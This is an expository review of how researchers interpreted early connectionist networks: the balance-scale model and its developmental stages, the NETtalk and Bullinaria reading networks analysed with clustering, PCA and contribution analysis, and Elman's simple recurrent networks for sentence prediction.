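A little progress in either layer makes it easier for the other to learn, so learning speeds up. This explains the first bend in the curve. The second bend occurs because the error signal in the learning rule shrinks as the outputs approach their targets. For simpler networks without the logistic function, researchers later derived an equation for the whole curve.

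### Conflict problems at epochs 20 and 40

If the network is closer to using distance at epoch 40 than at epoch 20, the same new experience should affect it differently at the two points. McClelland and Jenkins tested this by taking the connections from each epoch and training the network on a set of conflict problems. Its performance gradually became random when training started from the epoch 20 connections, but a single pass through the set moved it to Rule 2 when training started from those at epoch 40.

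The failure at epoch 20 makes sense because weight alone cannot predict the outcome of conflict problems. Of the 200 possible conflict problems, the heavier side goes down in 88 and up in 88, and the scale balances in the other 24. A network that represents only weight gets contradictory corrections, which weaken its use of weight without replacing it.

At epoch 40, correcting the network's errors can strengthen the influence of distance. A Rule 1 network makes its large errors on problems in which the heavier side does *not* go down, and in all of these the other side has the greater distance. The corrections therefore strengthen the influence of distance, as long as the distance units already respond to which side has the greater distance.

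Siegler had found a similar difference in children. He gave 5- and 8-year-olds who used Rule 1 either distance problems or conflict problems and let them see the outcomes. After distance problems, children of both ages were very likely to use Rule 2. After conflict problems, the older children usually advanced to Rule 2 or Rule 3, while the younger ones stayed with Rule 1 or became inconsistent. When Siegler asked children early in the Rule 1 phase to copy an arrangement of weights on the scale, they usually got the number of weights right but rarely chose the right pegs. Once younger children had learned to represent distance correctly, they could also learn from conflict problems.

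The test at epochs 20 and 40 supports the interpretation of the connections because it intervenes in training instead of only describing it. But McClelland and Jenkins describe the test in a few sentences and do not say how many conflict problems or runs they used. Eric Jenkins's own simulations were closer to Siegler's experiments and give more detail.

Jenkins used a similar network with two extra output units to indicate which side had the greater distance. He first trained only the weight part, for 50 epochs, until the network followed Rule 1 perfectly. From this starting point, he trained it for 40 epochs on 16 problems. The network learned Rule 2 when 12 of the 16 were distance problems, but stayed at Rule 1 when 12 were conflict problems.

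He then returned to the starting point and trained the network for 25 epochs solely to identify the greater distance, leaving the connections to the two original outputs unchanged. This did not change the network's answers on the balance task. But when he then gave it the same conflict problems that had not helped before, it learned to solve distance problems, and its accuracy on conflict-distance and conflict-balance problems rose from 0 to 50 per cent. Its accuracy on conflict-weight problems fell from 100 to 75 per cent, as expected of a child moving towards Rule 3.

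To see what had changed inside the network, Jenkins recorded the activations of the distance units for 15 arrangements: five with more distance on the left, five with more on the right and five with equal distances. Before training, the plotted points for all 15 were almost the same. They formed three groups after distance training, but not after conflict training alone. They also formed three groups when training on distance reports came before conflict training. The plots are weaker evidence than the training results because they are based on activations and because Jenkins chose which units to average together after looking at their activations. The training results show that a change inside the network can determine whether it learns from later training, even when that change has no effect on its answers.

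### The built-in separation and the biased training

One objection is that the network develops in stages because McClelland designed it to. McClelland and Jenkins agree that two of their assumptions are crucial, namely that weight and distance have separate hidden units and that the training favours weight. With unbiased training, the network would learn about weight and distance at the same speed. Without separate hidden units, the stages are much less clear. Dawson and Zimmerman (2003), in *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale*, report that with neither assumption the network learned too quickly and often skipped the first two stages.

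Later models show that separating weight from distance is not always necessary. Thomas Shultz and colleagues used cascade-correlation, a procedure that starts with no hidden units and adds them as needed. Their first model kept weight and distance together, and most of its 16 runs went through all four stages in order. It added one new training problem per epoch to represent a child's gradually changing experience. Their second model used all 625 problems without repeats and built weight's advantage into the network's initial structure instead.

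All these models depend on weight having an early advantage over distance, but that advantage could have different sources. McClelland and Jenkins suggest that weight might be more noticeable, or that children might already have learned the order of weights. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, add that distance is a more complex relation because it depends on the positions of both the weights and the fulcrum. The network offers an explanation of how gradual learning can lead to stages once weight has an advantage, but it doesn't explain why children attend to weight first.

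The separation matters more for interpreting the connections, because it let McClelland and Jenkins know before training which connections concerned distance and look for order in those. Dawson and Zimmerman trained a network in which every input connected to every hidden unit, and none of its four hidden units specialised in weight or distance alone. Such a network would have no separate group of distance connections to watch between epochs 20 and 40.

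### Whether a network can learn the torque rule

McClelland and Jenkins also admit that their network can never master Rule 4, although some people do. They suggest that people can strictly follow Rule 4 only by doing explicit arithmetic, whereas the network models implicit knowledge.

A network with separate hidden units for weight and distance could in principle follow the torque rule. Comparing two products is the same as comparing two sums of logarithms, so weight and distance could each contribute a logarithm to the output's total. But close cases require large contributions. For example, three weights at distance 5 have a torque of 15, and four at distance 4 have a torque of 16. To get this problem right under McClelland's scoring, the logarithmic method would need weight and distance to each contribute up to about 17 to an output's total. In the printed run, no connection is much larger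 than 6, so two hidden units can contribute only about 6 in either direction.

Dawson and Zimmerman's network answered all 625 problems correctly after 4,120 passes through the full list. Its units used a bell-shaped activation function, so each one came on only for totals within a certain band. Dawson and Zimmerman examined the connections, then concentrated on the totals reaching the four hidden units. Ignoring sign, these totals correlated at 0.97, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.97 with a simple adding rule, which compares weight *plus* distance on the two sides. Their correlations with the difference in torque were lower, at 0.92, 0.92, 0.87 and 0.92.

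The gap between these two sets of figures is not very informative by itself. A unit's total is a sum of separate contributions from the inputs and cannot include a product of weight and distance. Over the 625 problems, the adding rule has a correlation of 0.95 with the torque difference, so such a unit with a correlation of 0.97 with the adding rule must have a correlation of 0.92 (0.95 × 0.97) with torque. It is more informative that the unit totals came so close to adding weight and distance equally.

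The adding rule is also not enough to explain the network's success, because it gives the right answer for only 573 of the 625 problems. For instance, it correctly predicts that two weights at distance 4 balance four at distance 2. But it also predicts that one weight at distance 5 balances three at distance 3, when in fact the side with three weights goes down. To separate these cases, the network must rely on details that the correlations leave out, either small departures from the adding rule or differences between its four units.

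A network could also get a perfect score on a fixed list of problems without mastering torque. Someone who can multiply can solve a problem with six weights or ten pegs. McClelland's network has no input unit for a sixth weight, and McClelland and Jenkins acknowledge that this kind of input prevents it from going beyond the values it has experienced.

In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007) ran new cascade-correlation networks and raised the torque objection again. They classified the networks' answers with latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts patterns of answers into groups. They concluded that the networks had not mastered torque and had acquired some rules never seen in people.

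In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) focused their reply on the strange rules. They argued that latent class analysis tends to find small groups that are unreliable and hard to interpret. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen responded in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* that these faults were less serious than Shultz and Takane claimed, and that Siegler's own scoring is close to a very restricted form of latent class analysis. This exchange was about how to classify answers, so it does not affect the evidence from the connections. Even if the classification of the strange rules were unreliable, that would not show that the networks had learned torque.

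### Whether the transitions are stages

McClelland and Jenkins regard the network's stage-like behaviour under continuous learning as its most impressive achievement. Critics doubted that children change in this way. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, describe development in tasks like this one as a progression through increasingly complex rules. If children replace one rule with another, the change from Rule 1 to Rule 2 could be abrupt in their thinking as well as in their answers.

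The main evidence for an abrupt change comes from a 2001 experiment by Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas with 314 children aged 6 to 10. In one part, the weights stayed equal while the difference in distance grew from problem to problem and then shrank again. Some children said "balance" until the difference was large enough, then kept answering correctly as it shrank to its smallest value. Jansen and van der Maas called this a sudden jump. Others went back to "balance", but at a smaller difference than the one where they had first switched. The researchers took this pattern, called hysteresis, as sufficient evidence of a discontinuous change. A third group switched at the same difference in both directions, as a fixed, graded sensitivity to distance would predict.

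Schapiro and McClelland gave the 1989 network the same test after each epoch from 5 to 60, where an epoch was now a full pass through the 1,750 problems. The network showed no sudden jumps or hysteresis, which was to be expected because nothing in it could change during a test.

They then added a small amount of random noise to the totals reaching the units. They also gave each dimension a "gain", a number g that multiplies the total reaching its hidden units, so that their activation becomes σ(g × total). After each answer, the procedure adjusted the gains to bring the outputs closer to the definite answer the network had just given. For example, if the network had answered "left side down" with outputs of 0.83 and 0.21, the adjustment moved them towards 1 and 0. The connections stayed fixed during each test, so any change within it came from attention and noise.

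| Pattern as distance rose and fell | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Same switching point both ways | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended network thus shows the supposed signs of discontinuity even though it changes gradually. Its sudden jumps were mostly small. In the most common jump for both children and the network, the first correct answer came at a distance difference of 2, and the only later improvement was on the smallest difference.

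The model does not account well for larger changes. Schapiro and McClelland compared scores before and after this part of the experiment, on a test where a score of one indicated Rule 1 and a score of four indicated Rule 2. Among the children who started at one and improved, 57 per cent moved to an intermediate score of two or three, compared with 89 per cent for the network. Of all the children, 6.7 per cent went directly from one to four, but this happened in only 0.4 per cent of the network's tests, and adding more noise did not make it more common.

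The simulation therefore undermines hysteresis as proof of discontinuous change, but it does not show that every child changes gradually. Other evidence for gradual change is also disputed. Children are more likely to give answers that fit a more advanced rule when the difference in torque is large, which suggests they respond to degrees of difference. Supporters of the rule-based view say this happens only with extreme differences, while Schapiro and McClelland see the trend at every level. In another experiment, people aged 9 to 20 adjusted the weight on one side to make the scale balance, and sensitivity to distance increased with age. McClelland and Jenkins caution that this might mean only that more of the older participants used distance at all.

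A competing model by Hedderik van Rijn and colleagues treats the use of distance as all or nothing, depending on whether the distance is noticeable enough to pass a threshold. This model can also produce all three patterns, but Schapiro and McClelland point out that van Rijn's team had not compared how often each pattern occurred in the model and in children. They add that the model assumes the changes in sensitivity during development, whereas the connectionist network produces them by learning. They accept that explicit rules may explain the minority of children who jumped straight to Rule 2.

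## Networks that read aloud and the limits of cluster analysis

The balance-scale network had 48 connections, few enough to print on a page. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had 18,629 connection weights. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) therefore used cluster analysis to look for structure in the activations of the hidden units instead. Other researchers later applied cluster analysis to other reading networks, and one of those networks shows how the method can mislead.

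Reading aloud is a good test for such methods because English spelling has both rules and exceptions. "Tint", "mint" and "hint" rhyme, but "pint" does not. If a network pronounces all four correctly, a good account of its hidden layer should explain how it handles both the regular words and the exception.

### What NETtalk's clusters showed

NETtalk read text through a window seven letters wide. Each position in the window had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. The input units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The output units described the middle letter's phoneme, or speech sound, using features such as voicing and tongue height, and also marked stress.

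Early in training on a child's transcribed speech, the network distinguished vowels from consonants but used one sound for all vowels and another for all consonants, so its speech sounded like babbling. Next it learned where words begin and end. After ten passes through the text, its speech was understandable.

Individual weights mattered little. Their average size was 0.8, yet Sejnowski and Rosenberg could change every weight by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction with little effect on performance. Some hidden units had a clear role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities.

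For the cluster analysis, they used a network that correctly pronounced 95 per cent of the phonemes in a list of 1,000 common words. They averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c" pronounced as /k/, which gave 79 points in 80 dimensions. The resulting tree separated vowels completely from consonants. Within these groups, vowels clustered mainly by letter and consonants more by sound.

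Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees had the same main structure. Reordering the units of a single network (permutation symmetry) could also produce different weights and the same tree, but each unit would then have a counterpart with the same function in the other networks, and they report that they could not find any. They concluded that the similarity between the networks lay in groups of units. They do not describe a systematic procedure for matching units, so they may have missed some matches.

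The split between vowels and consonants could have come from the designers, because the output features described the two classes partly in different terms. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, trained a version that replaced these features with a separate output unit for each phoneme. The split reappeared, with only two exceptions.

Below the main split, though, the earlier pattern reversed, with vowels now grouped by tongue position and consonants by letter. Rosenberg had changed the output code, averaged activations by phoneme instead of by letter-to-sound correspondence, and measured similarity by correlation instead of distance. Any of these changes could have caused the reversal, so only the main split seems reliable.

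The vowel grouping was surprising because nothing in this version of the network encoded tongue position. Rosenberg traced it to the spellings in the dictionary. Vowels made with the tongue in similar positions tend to share spellings, as the vowels of "beat" and "bit" often share "e" and "i". The frequency of each letter in a vowel's spellings predicted where in the mouth the vowel is made almost as well as the hidden activations did, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.96. Spelling predicted tongue height less well (0.79, against 0.96 for the activations). These correlations come from ten vowels and three or four predictors, so fairly high values can arise by chance, and the 0.79 was not statistically significant.

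The map of vowels in the hidden layer may therefore come largely from English spelling. Even an untrained network would show some of it, because random weights also turn similar letters into similar activations. A tree for an untrained network would have shown how much of the structure came from learning, but neither paper reports one. Rosenberg did check the clusters against the network's mistakes on 1,000 new words. The network mostly confused vowels with other vowels, especially those made in similar positions, so the grouping was at least somewhat related to its behaviour.

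### A reading network that clusters "pint" with "tint"

Bullinaria analysed a reading model descended from NETtalk. The model has a 13-letter window, 300 hidden units and a separate output unit for each phoneme. NETtalk's designers had to align letters with phonemes by hand, but this model compared all possible alignments of a word and trained on the one that already gave the smallest error. After training, it correctly pronounced all 2,998 one-syllable words in its training set, including the exceptions, and 98.8 per cent of 166 non-words, made-up words that test whether a reader can apply spelling rules.

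When Bullinaria clustered the average hidden activations for the 65 main letter-to-sound correspondences, vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly formed separate groups. But a cluster tree of 72 individual words containing "i" grouped "pint" with "tint" and "give" with "gibe", and put the whole family of regular words ending in "-ind" in the wrong main group. The tree reflected the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it, but not the exceptions that the network had also learned.

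The distances between the words were all similar (mean 3.8, standard deviation 0.8), as were those between the 65 averages (mean 4.0, standard deviation 0.6). This was one warning sign, because the clustering procedure always produces a tree, even when the distances differ too little to support one.

Another problem is that distance counts every hidden unit equally, although the output weights make some units matter far more than others. Suppose a network has two hidden units, A and B, and an output unit for the long "i" of "pint". The output unit has a bias of −5.5, and its weights are 1 from A and 20 from B. The activations below are invented.

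| Word | Activation of A | Activation of B | Total at the long-"i" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tint | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| pint | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| pine | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.93 |

The distance from "pint" to "tint" is 0.3 and the distance from "pint" to "pine" is 0.8, so cluster analysis groups "pint" with "tint". But the output depends mostly on B, which is the same for "pint" and "pine", and the network pronounces both with a long "i".

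PCA separated the averages for vowels, consonants and silent letters on its first two components, but it again put "give" and the "-ind" words in the wrong group. Bullinaria attributes these errors to variation being spread across too many components. The first three components accounted for 9.6, 7.8 and 6.7 per cent of the variation, so a plot of the first two showed only 17 per cent of it, and a plot of all three only 24 per cent.

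This can't be the whole explanation, because the cluster analysis used all 300 dimensions and still misplaced the exceptions. Bullinaria also tried multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that the order of their distances changes as little as possible. The plot for individual words preserved that order well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the exceptions remained a problem. Showing the distances more accurately doesn't help if they don't reflect what matters to the output.

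The model had about ten times as many hidden units as it needed, because Bullinaria wanted a network that would fail gradually when damaged. But a version with only 30 hidden units also had its exceptions in the wrong clusters. Its first three eigenvalues were 0.174, 0.117 and 0.086, and its PCA plots were only slightly better.

### Why discriminant analysis could separate random groups

An analyst who already knows which words have a long "i" and which have a short "i" can use discriminant analysis to look for a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. The method finds the direction along which differences between the groups account for the largest share of the total variation. If that share is 1, all the words in a group have the same position along that direction.

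With 160 words, Bullinaria obtained a share of 1.0000, but he obtained the same share when he assigned the words to two groups at random. This is unsurprising, because the analysis can adjust 300 numbers, one for each hidden unit, to fit only 160 labels.

With all 511 training examples of the two sounds, the share was 0.98 for the true groups and 0.61 for random ones. For two groups, discriminant analysis is equivalent to a linear regression that predicts the group from the activations, so the expected share with random labels is the number of hidden units divided by one less than the number of points. This is 300/510 = 0.59, close to the 0.61 observed. The direction found for the true groups failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly, so the higher share does not show that the analysis had found the distinction the network uses.

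Bullinaria then generated 14,766 words and non-words to get a more accurate direction. The two groups now overlapped. He adjusted the direction in small steps until every item was on the correct side, but the items closest to the border were not the ones whose pronunciation was hardest for the network to determine.

The same adjustment could also separate random groups. The conference version, Bullinaria's *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (1994), makes clear that he ran this test on the training examples. A standard result in geometry is that randomly labelled points can usually be separated if there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions. The limit here is about 600 points, and there were 511. With 30 hidden units the limit is about 60, and the procedure could no longer separate the random groups.

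Researchers still train simple classifiers on a network's activations to find out what it represents, and Bullinaria's random groups remain a useful control for this approach. If a method can also separate meaningless groups, its success in separating meaningful ones is weak evidence that the network uses the distinction between them.

### Using the output weights as a map

The network already has its own directions for distinguishing phonemes, namely its output weights. For phoneme j, Bullinaria calculated

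projectionⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ − θⱼ,

where aᵢ is the activation of hidden unit i, wᵢⱼ is its weight to the output unit for phoneme j, and θⱼ is that unit's threshold. This is simply the total that reaches the output unit before the logistic function. A positive value means that the output is above 0.5.

Each phoneme gives one axis, and the 38 axes are nearly at right angles, with a mean angle of 84 degrees between them. On a plot with short "i" on one axis and long "i" on the other, the two groups separate correctly. "Pint" is on the long side, close to the border. Regular words with irregular neighbours, such as "hive" (compare "give"), and words with two pronunciations, such as "wind", are there too. "Sieve" is also near the edge of its region, because its spelling is unusual.

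The plot also shows how far off discriminant analysis was. Its direction was 113 degrees from the one given by the output weights (or 67 degrees, since the sign of a discriminant direction is arbitrary), and still 63 degrees away after adjustment. In the network with 30 hidden units, the angles were only 24 degrees before adjustment and 3 degrees after. Spare hidden units had made it easier for the method to find a direction that the network did not use.

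If the network pronounces "pint" correctly, output-weight projection cannot put it in the wrong group, because the plot displays the network's answers in a less compressed form. For the same reason, the plot shows how clearly the network distinguishes "pint" from the short-"i" words, but not how the hidden units detect the difference between "pint" and "tint". To explain that, an analyst would also have to examine the weights from the letters to the hidden units. The method is also more complicated for networks such as NETtalk, in which each phoneme activates several output units.

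### How words move during training and after damage

Bullinaria also uses the map to describe learning, although his printed plots show only the trained network and the effects of damage. When training starts from small random weights, all the hidden activations are near 0.5. Every word therefore starts near the same point, whose coordinate for phoneme j is

Aⱼ = ½Σᵢ wᵢⱼ − θⱼ.

Words with an unambiguous spelling then move directly toward the correct region. Training pulls exceptions and their regular neighbours in two directions, because the weight changes from "tint" and "mint" oppose those from "pint". These words enter the correct region last and stay closest to its border. Common words receive more training, so even common exceptions can end up well inside the correct region.

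If a word near the border takes longer to pronounce, this account predicts that people will be slower to read rare exceptions than rare regular words, with no such difference for common words. Bullinaria reports that the account broadly agrees with experiments on naming times and with the order in which children learn to read different kinds of words.

He warns against taking the account of learning too literally, because the output weights and thresholds change at the same time as the hidden activations. His own figures show that this effect can be large. The values of Aⱼ average −50.3 in the trained network, but they should be much closer to zero at the start of training, when small positive and negative weights largely cancel out. A word whose hidden activations were all 0.5 both before and after training would therefore seem to move a long way, from near the centre of a map drawn with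 the starting weights to about 50 units below zero on every axis of a map drawn with the final weights.

Tracking words across checkpoints requires choosing which weights to use for the map. If the map uses the final weights, words move only because their hidden activations change, but their early positions do not match the early outputs. Using each checkpoint's own weights makes the positions match the outputs, but words then move because both the activations and the map change.

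The effects of damaging the trained network are easier to follow. In the simplest case, Bullinaria multiplied all the weights and thresholds by the same number between 0 and 1. As this number fell, the hidden activations moved back towards 0.5, and all the words drifted in roughly the same direction across the map. The first to cross a border were those nearest it, mostly rare words with irregular pronunciations, and the network usually began to pronounce them as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, which can follow a brain injury, make the same kind of error.

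Bullinaria tested five other kinds of damage in the conference paper. Reducing every weight by a constant amount, adding noise to the weights, removing connections and removing hidden units all affected exceptions more than regular words. Clipping, which limits how large any weight can be, did not have this effect. The map helps to explain this difference. Clipping moved different words by very different amounts, so those that started near a border were not necessarily the first to cross it.

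### Contributions: weights and activations together

Activations leave out the output weights, while weights alone do not show how strongly each unit responds to a given word. Contribution analysis, which Sanger introduced in 1989 with a small version of NETtalk, combines the two. Sanger defined the contribution of hidden unit i to output unit j as

cᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × aᵢ × (sign of the target),

where the sign is positive if the output unit should be on and negative if it should be off. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the correct answer.

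Without the sign, the contributions of A and B in the invented example are (0.9, 2) for "tint", (0.9, 8) for "pint" and (0.1, 8) for "pine". "Pint" is now 6 away from "tint" and only 0.8 from "pine", so clustering the contributions puts it in the correct group. With the sign included, "tint" becomes (−0.9, −2), because its long-"i" output should be off. Both hidden units push that output the wrong way, toward on, but the negative bias keeps it off.

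Bullinaria also used contributions to judge how fragile a network is. If one contribution is larger than the total reaching the output unit, removing it changes the sign of the total and usually the answer. For "pint", B contributes 8 to a total of 3.4, so the network depends on B for this word. In another simple model, every pattern depended on at least one such contribution when the network was as small as possible, but none did when the network had more than about 150 hidden units. Small networks are easier to interpret, but their response to damage is a poor guide to how large networks respond.

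Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* (1993), applied the method to cascade-correlation networks, which add hidden units as they learn. These networks also have direct connections from the inputs to the outputs, which an analysis of hidden activations would miss. Shultz and Elman calculated the contribution of every connection into an output unit and ran a PCA on the results.

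One of their tasks was to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point belonged to. The networks learned this, but the components did not separate the spirals. The sign of the target was a likely cause. Each point on one spiral has a mirror image on the other, and the networks treated the two as opposites. Reversing the sign for one spiral therefore made mirrored points look the same, which removed the distinction the networks had learned. *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks* (Shultz and Oshima-Takane, 1994) left the sign out, which is also more natural because a network has no access to the target while computing its answer.

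However, the spirals still did not separate. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks* (1994), Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane traced this to running PCA on a correlation matrix, as many statistics programs do by default, instead of a covariance matrix. Using correlations amounts to rescaling each contribution to a standard deviation of 1, which cancels the size of the weight. In the invented example, multiplying B's activations by 20 changes nothing, because they are then divided by a standard deviation that is also 20 times larger. After this rescaling, "pint" is the same distance, 2.12, from "tint" and "pine".

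A covariance matrix keeps the sizes of the weights. When Shultz and colleagues used one to analyse a spiral network, two components together separated the spirals except for 11 of the 97 points on each. They obtained similar results for two other networks. In a continuous version of the exclusive-or task, the largest component accounted for 44.3 per cent of the variation and distinguished the two correct answers. Two smaller components varied with the two inputs.

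These clearer plots result partly from the method. The contributions and the bias add up to the total at the output unit, so a covariance analysis gives the most importance to whatever affects the output most, and is likely to find a component that follows the correct answers. A stricter test would be to use the components to predict which errors will appear when a particular hidden unit is removed, a use that Shultz and colleagues suggest for the method.

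### Whether a trained network is a theory of reading

*What connectionist models learn* (Hanson and Burr, 1990) reviews this area of research, and Bullinaria recommends it as an introduction. One of the published responses was Golden's (1990) commentary, *Are connectionist models just statistical pattern classifiers?* Rosenberg's work on NETtalk gives some reason to ask this, because the vowel map in the hidden layer was largely present in the spelling statistics of the dictionary.

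McCloskey (1991) raised a more general objection in *Networks and Theories*. He argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they can help researchers develop theories. A network may learn to pronounce thousands of words and match human naming times without anyone knowing why. The match might depend on the hypothesis being tested, such as that people read regular words and exceptions with a single system. It might also depend on the number of hidden units or the choice of training words. Until researchers can tell these possibilities apart, the network itself still needs to be explained.

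In reply, Seidenberg's *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) distinguished two ways of using networks. Researchers can use them to implement an existing theory, in which case the network works rather like a statistical tool for complex data. They can also treat connectionism as a small set of general principles that apply in many domains, and use them to develop theories that explain behaviour instead of only describing it. Goldsmith (1998) traces this contrast between descriptive and explanatory theories to Noam Chomsky and cites Seidenberg's version as perhaps the most explicit defence against this kind of criticism.

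The two positions are largely compatible. McCloskey is right that training a network does not explain why it succeeds, and Seidenberg's principles explain a behaviour only if someone shows that they produce it. Bullinaria's work on damage comes close to showing this for the principle that weight changes from consistent examples add up, while those from inconsistent examples partly cancel out. This principle is not specific to reading, and it explains why exceptions are close to the borders and why several kinds of damage affect them first.

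None of the six kinds of damage to the network produced phonological dyslexia, in which people can still read familiar words but have lost the ability to read non-words. This makes sense if reading non-words depends on the regular mapping, which damage affects last. In the rival dual-route theory, readers have one route for familiar words and another for spelling rules. Either route can fail separately, which accounts for both disorders. Bullinaria concluded that the dual-route model was "not dead yet".

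## A sentence-prediction network and principal components of its states

The reading networks processed each letter together with a fixed number of its neighbours. A fixed window suits sentences less well, because words that depend on each other can be far apart. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" is plural because of "boys", four words earlier, and a longer relative clause would separate them further. Jeffrey Elman, of the University of California, San Diego, built a network that takes in one word at a time and keeps a trace of the earlier words in its hidden units. He then used PCA to follow the hidden activations, rather than the weights, through a sentence. He later used an argument about weights to explain why the order of training mattered.

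### A network that receives its own previous state

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, introduced the simple recurrent network. To the usual layers it adds one context unit for each hidden unit. After every word, the network copies its hidden activations to the context units, which then feed the hidden units along with the next word. The total reaching hidden unit i at step t is

netᵢ(t) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σₖ uᵢₖhₖ(t − 1) + bᵢ,

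where x is the current input, h(t − 1) holds the hidden activations from the previous step, w and u are trainable weights, and b is the bias. An ordinary layered network lacks only the middle term. Michael Jordan had earlier designed a network that fed back its outputs. Elman fed back the hidden activations instead. Hidden units have no fixed targets, so training can shape what they retain.

A hidden unit can retain information about an earlier word by feeding back to itself, but one unit is not enough to track the main subject of a sentence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a unit should be on while the main subject is plural. Its feedback weight is 6 and its bias is −3. "Boys" adds 3 to its total input, "boy" subtracts 3, and no other word affects it. If the unit starts at 0.5, "boys who" takes it to 0.95 and then 0.94, while "boy who" takes it to 0.05 and then 0.06. The unit still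 carries the subject's number one word later. But in "boy who boys chase", the second noun raises the unit from 0.06 to 0.59, overwriting the main subject's number. A much stronger feedback weight would prevent this, but the first noun of the next sentence would then also have little effect. The effect of "boys" has to depend on its place in the sentence, so other hidden units must represent that place.

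One of Elman's first tests used two- and three-word sentences made from 29 nouns and verbs. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that "cat" and "dog" are alike. The network had to predict the next word. After six passes through 10,000 sentences, Elman froze the weights, averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its occurrences, and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and people from animals.

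According to a footnote in the paper, Tony Plate had pointed out to Elman that averaging could produce such a tree without any learning. The hidden activations depend partly on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their averages could be similar even if the weights were random. Elman recommended checking the result by clustering individual occurrences. An untrained network would be another useful control, as it would have been for NETtalk.

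Cluster trees also do not show the directions in which states differ or the order in which the network passes through them, and these matter most in a sentence. Elman therefore used PCA for longer sentences.

### Sentences with clauses inside them

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used an artificial language with ten nouns and names, twelve verbs, "who" and a full stop. Verbs agree with their subjects in number. Some verbs require an object ("chase"), some allow one ("see"), and some cannot take one ("walk"). Relative clauses complicate both rules. In "dog who cat chases sees girl", for example, no noun follows "chases" because its object, "dog", comes earlier.

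The network had 70 hidden units, with a small extra layer on either side. *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (Rohde and Plaut, 1997), which later re-examined Elman's experiments, reports 6,936 trainable weights in this architecture. Of these, 4,900 run from the 70 context units to the 70 hidden units, so most of the weights are used to combine the previous state with the new word.

Elman trained the network in stages, with five passes through 10,000 simple sentences and then five through each of three further sets, in which 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the sentences had relative clauses. He then tested it on new sentences. The next word can't be predicted with certainty, so he compared the network's outputs with the probability of each possible next word. The error was 0.177, down from 12.45 before training, while activating all the output units equally would have given 1.92. The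 average cosine between outputs and probabilities, which is 1 when their proportions match perfectly, was 0.852.

The network's predictions also followed the grammar in harder cases. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a plural verb. A network that relied only on nearby words would have made a different prediction, because the nearest noun is singular and "chases" normally needs an object after it.

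### One pair of sentences, word by word

To see how the network did this, Elman froze the weights, recorded the 70 hidden activations after every word, and ran a PCA on their covariance matrix. He then plotted how the state moved along selected components as the network read a sentence. The second component encoded whether the main subject was singular or plural.

Two of his test sentences, both new to the network, were "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The table shows them side by side, with what the grammar allows after each word.

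| Word just read | What may come next | Difference along component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| boy / boys | a verb agreeing with this noun, or "who" | present |
| who | a noun, or a verb agreeing with the main subject | present |
| boys | a plural verb that can take an object, or "who" | present |
| chase | the main verb, singular after "boy" and plural after "boys" | present |
| chases / chase | a noun | gone |
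| boy | a full stop, or "who" | gone |

The three words after the first noun, "who boys chase", are the same in both sentences, so any difference in the hidden state after them must have come through the context units. The network's correct predictions already imply that such a difference exists. The PCA also shows that the difference lies largely along one direction, persists after the embedded "boys", and disappears once the main verb has made it irrelevant.

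The network's states for the simpler pair "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" differed only slightly, and only until the verb. Elman notes in a later chapter, *Language as a dynamical system*, that how long such a difference lasts depends on the task. Prediction requires the subject's number only up to the verb, but another task could require it for longer.

### Verb types and depth of embedding

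Other components separated other grammatical properties.

| Components | What varied along them |
|---|---|
| 2 | number of the main subject |
| 4 | noun or verb |
| 1 and 3 | verb type, and whether a noun was subject or object |
| 1 and 11 | depth of embedding |

As the network processed "boy chases boy", its state moved across the plane of principal components 1 and 11, from the lower left for the subject, to a point higher and further left for the verb, then to the upper middle for the object. A relative clause produced the same shape, shifted left and slightly down, and a clause inside that one shifted the shape further. The position of the shape therefore indicated how deeply the current clause was embedded.

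This pattern bears on a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They held that a set of active units can show which concepts are present but not how they fit together, so it cannot distinguish two thoughts made of the same parts. In Elman's network, the same word produced different states depending on its role and its clause. For example, "boy" as the main subject produced a different state from "boy" as the object of an embedded verb.

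A conventional parser uses a stack, which stores unfinished clauses and returns to them in order. The shifted paths do a similar job less exactly. Elman reports that the states became unreliable after about three levels of embedding, and that this hurt predictions most when a clause interrupted the main one. The network does not need to track depth when clauses follow one another at the end of a sentence, but it still distinguished successive clauses. People also struggle with several interrupting clauses, though possibly for a different reason.

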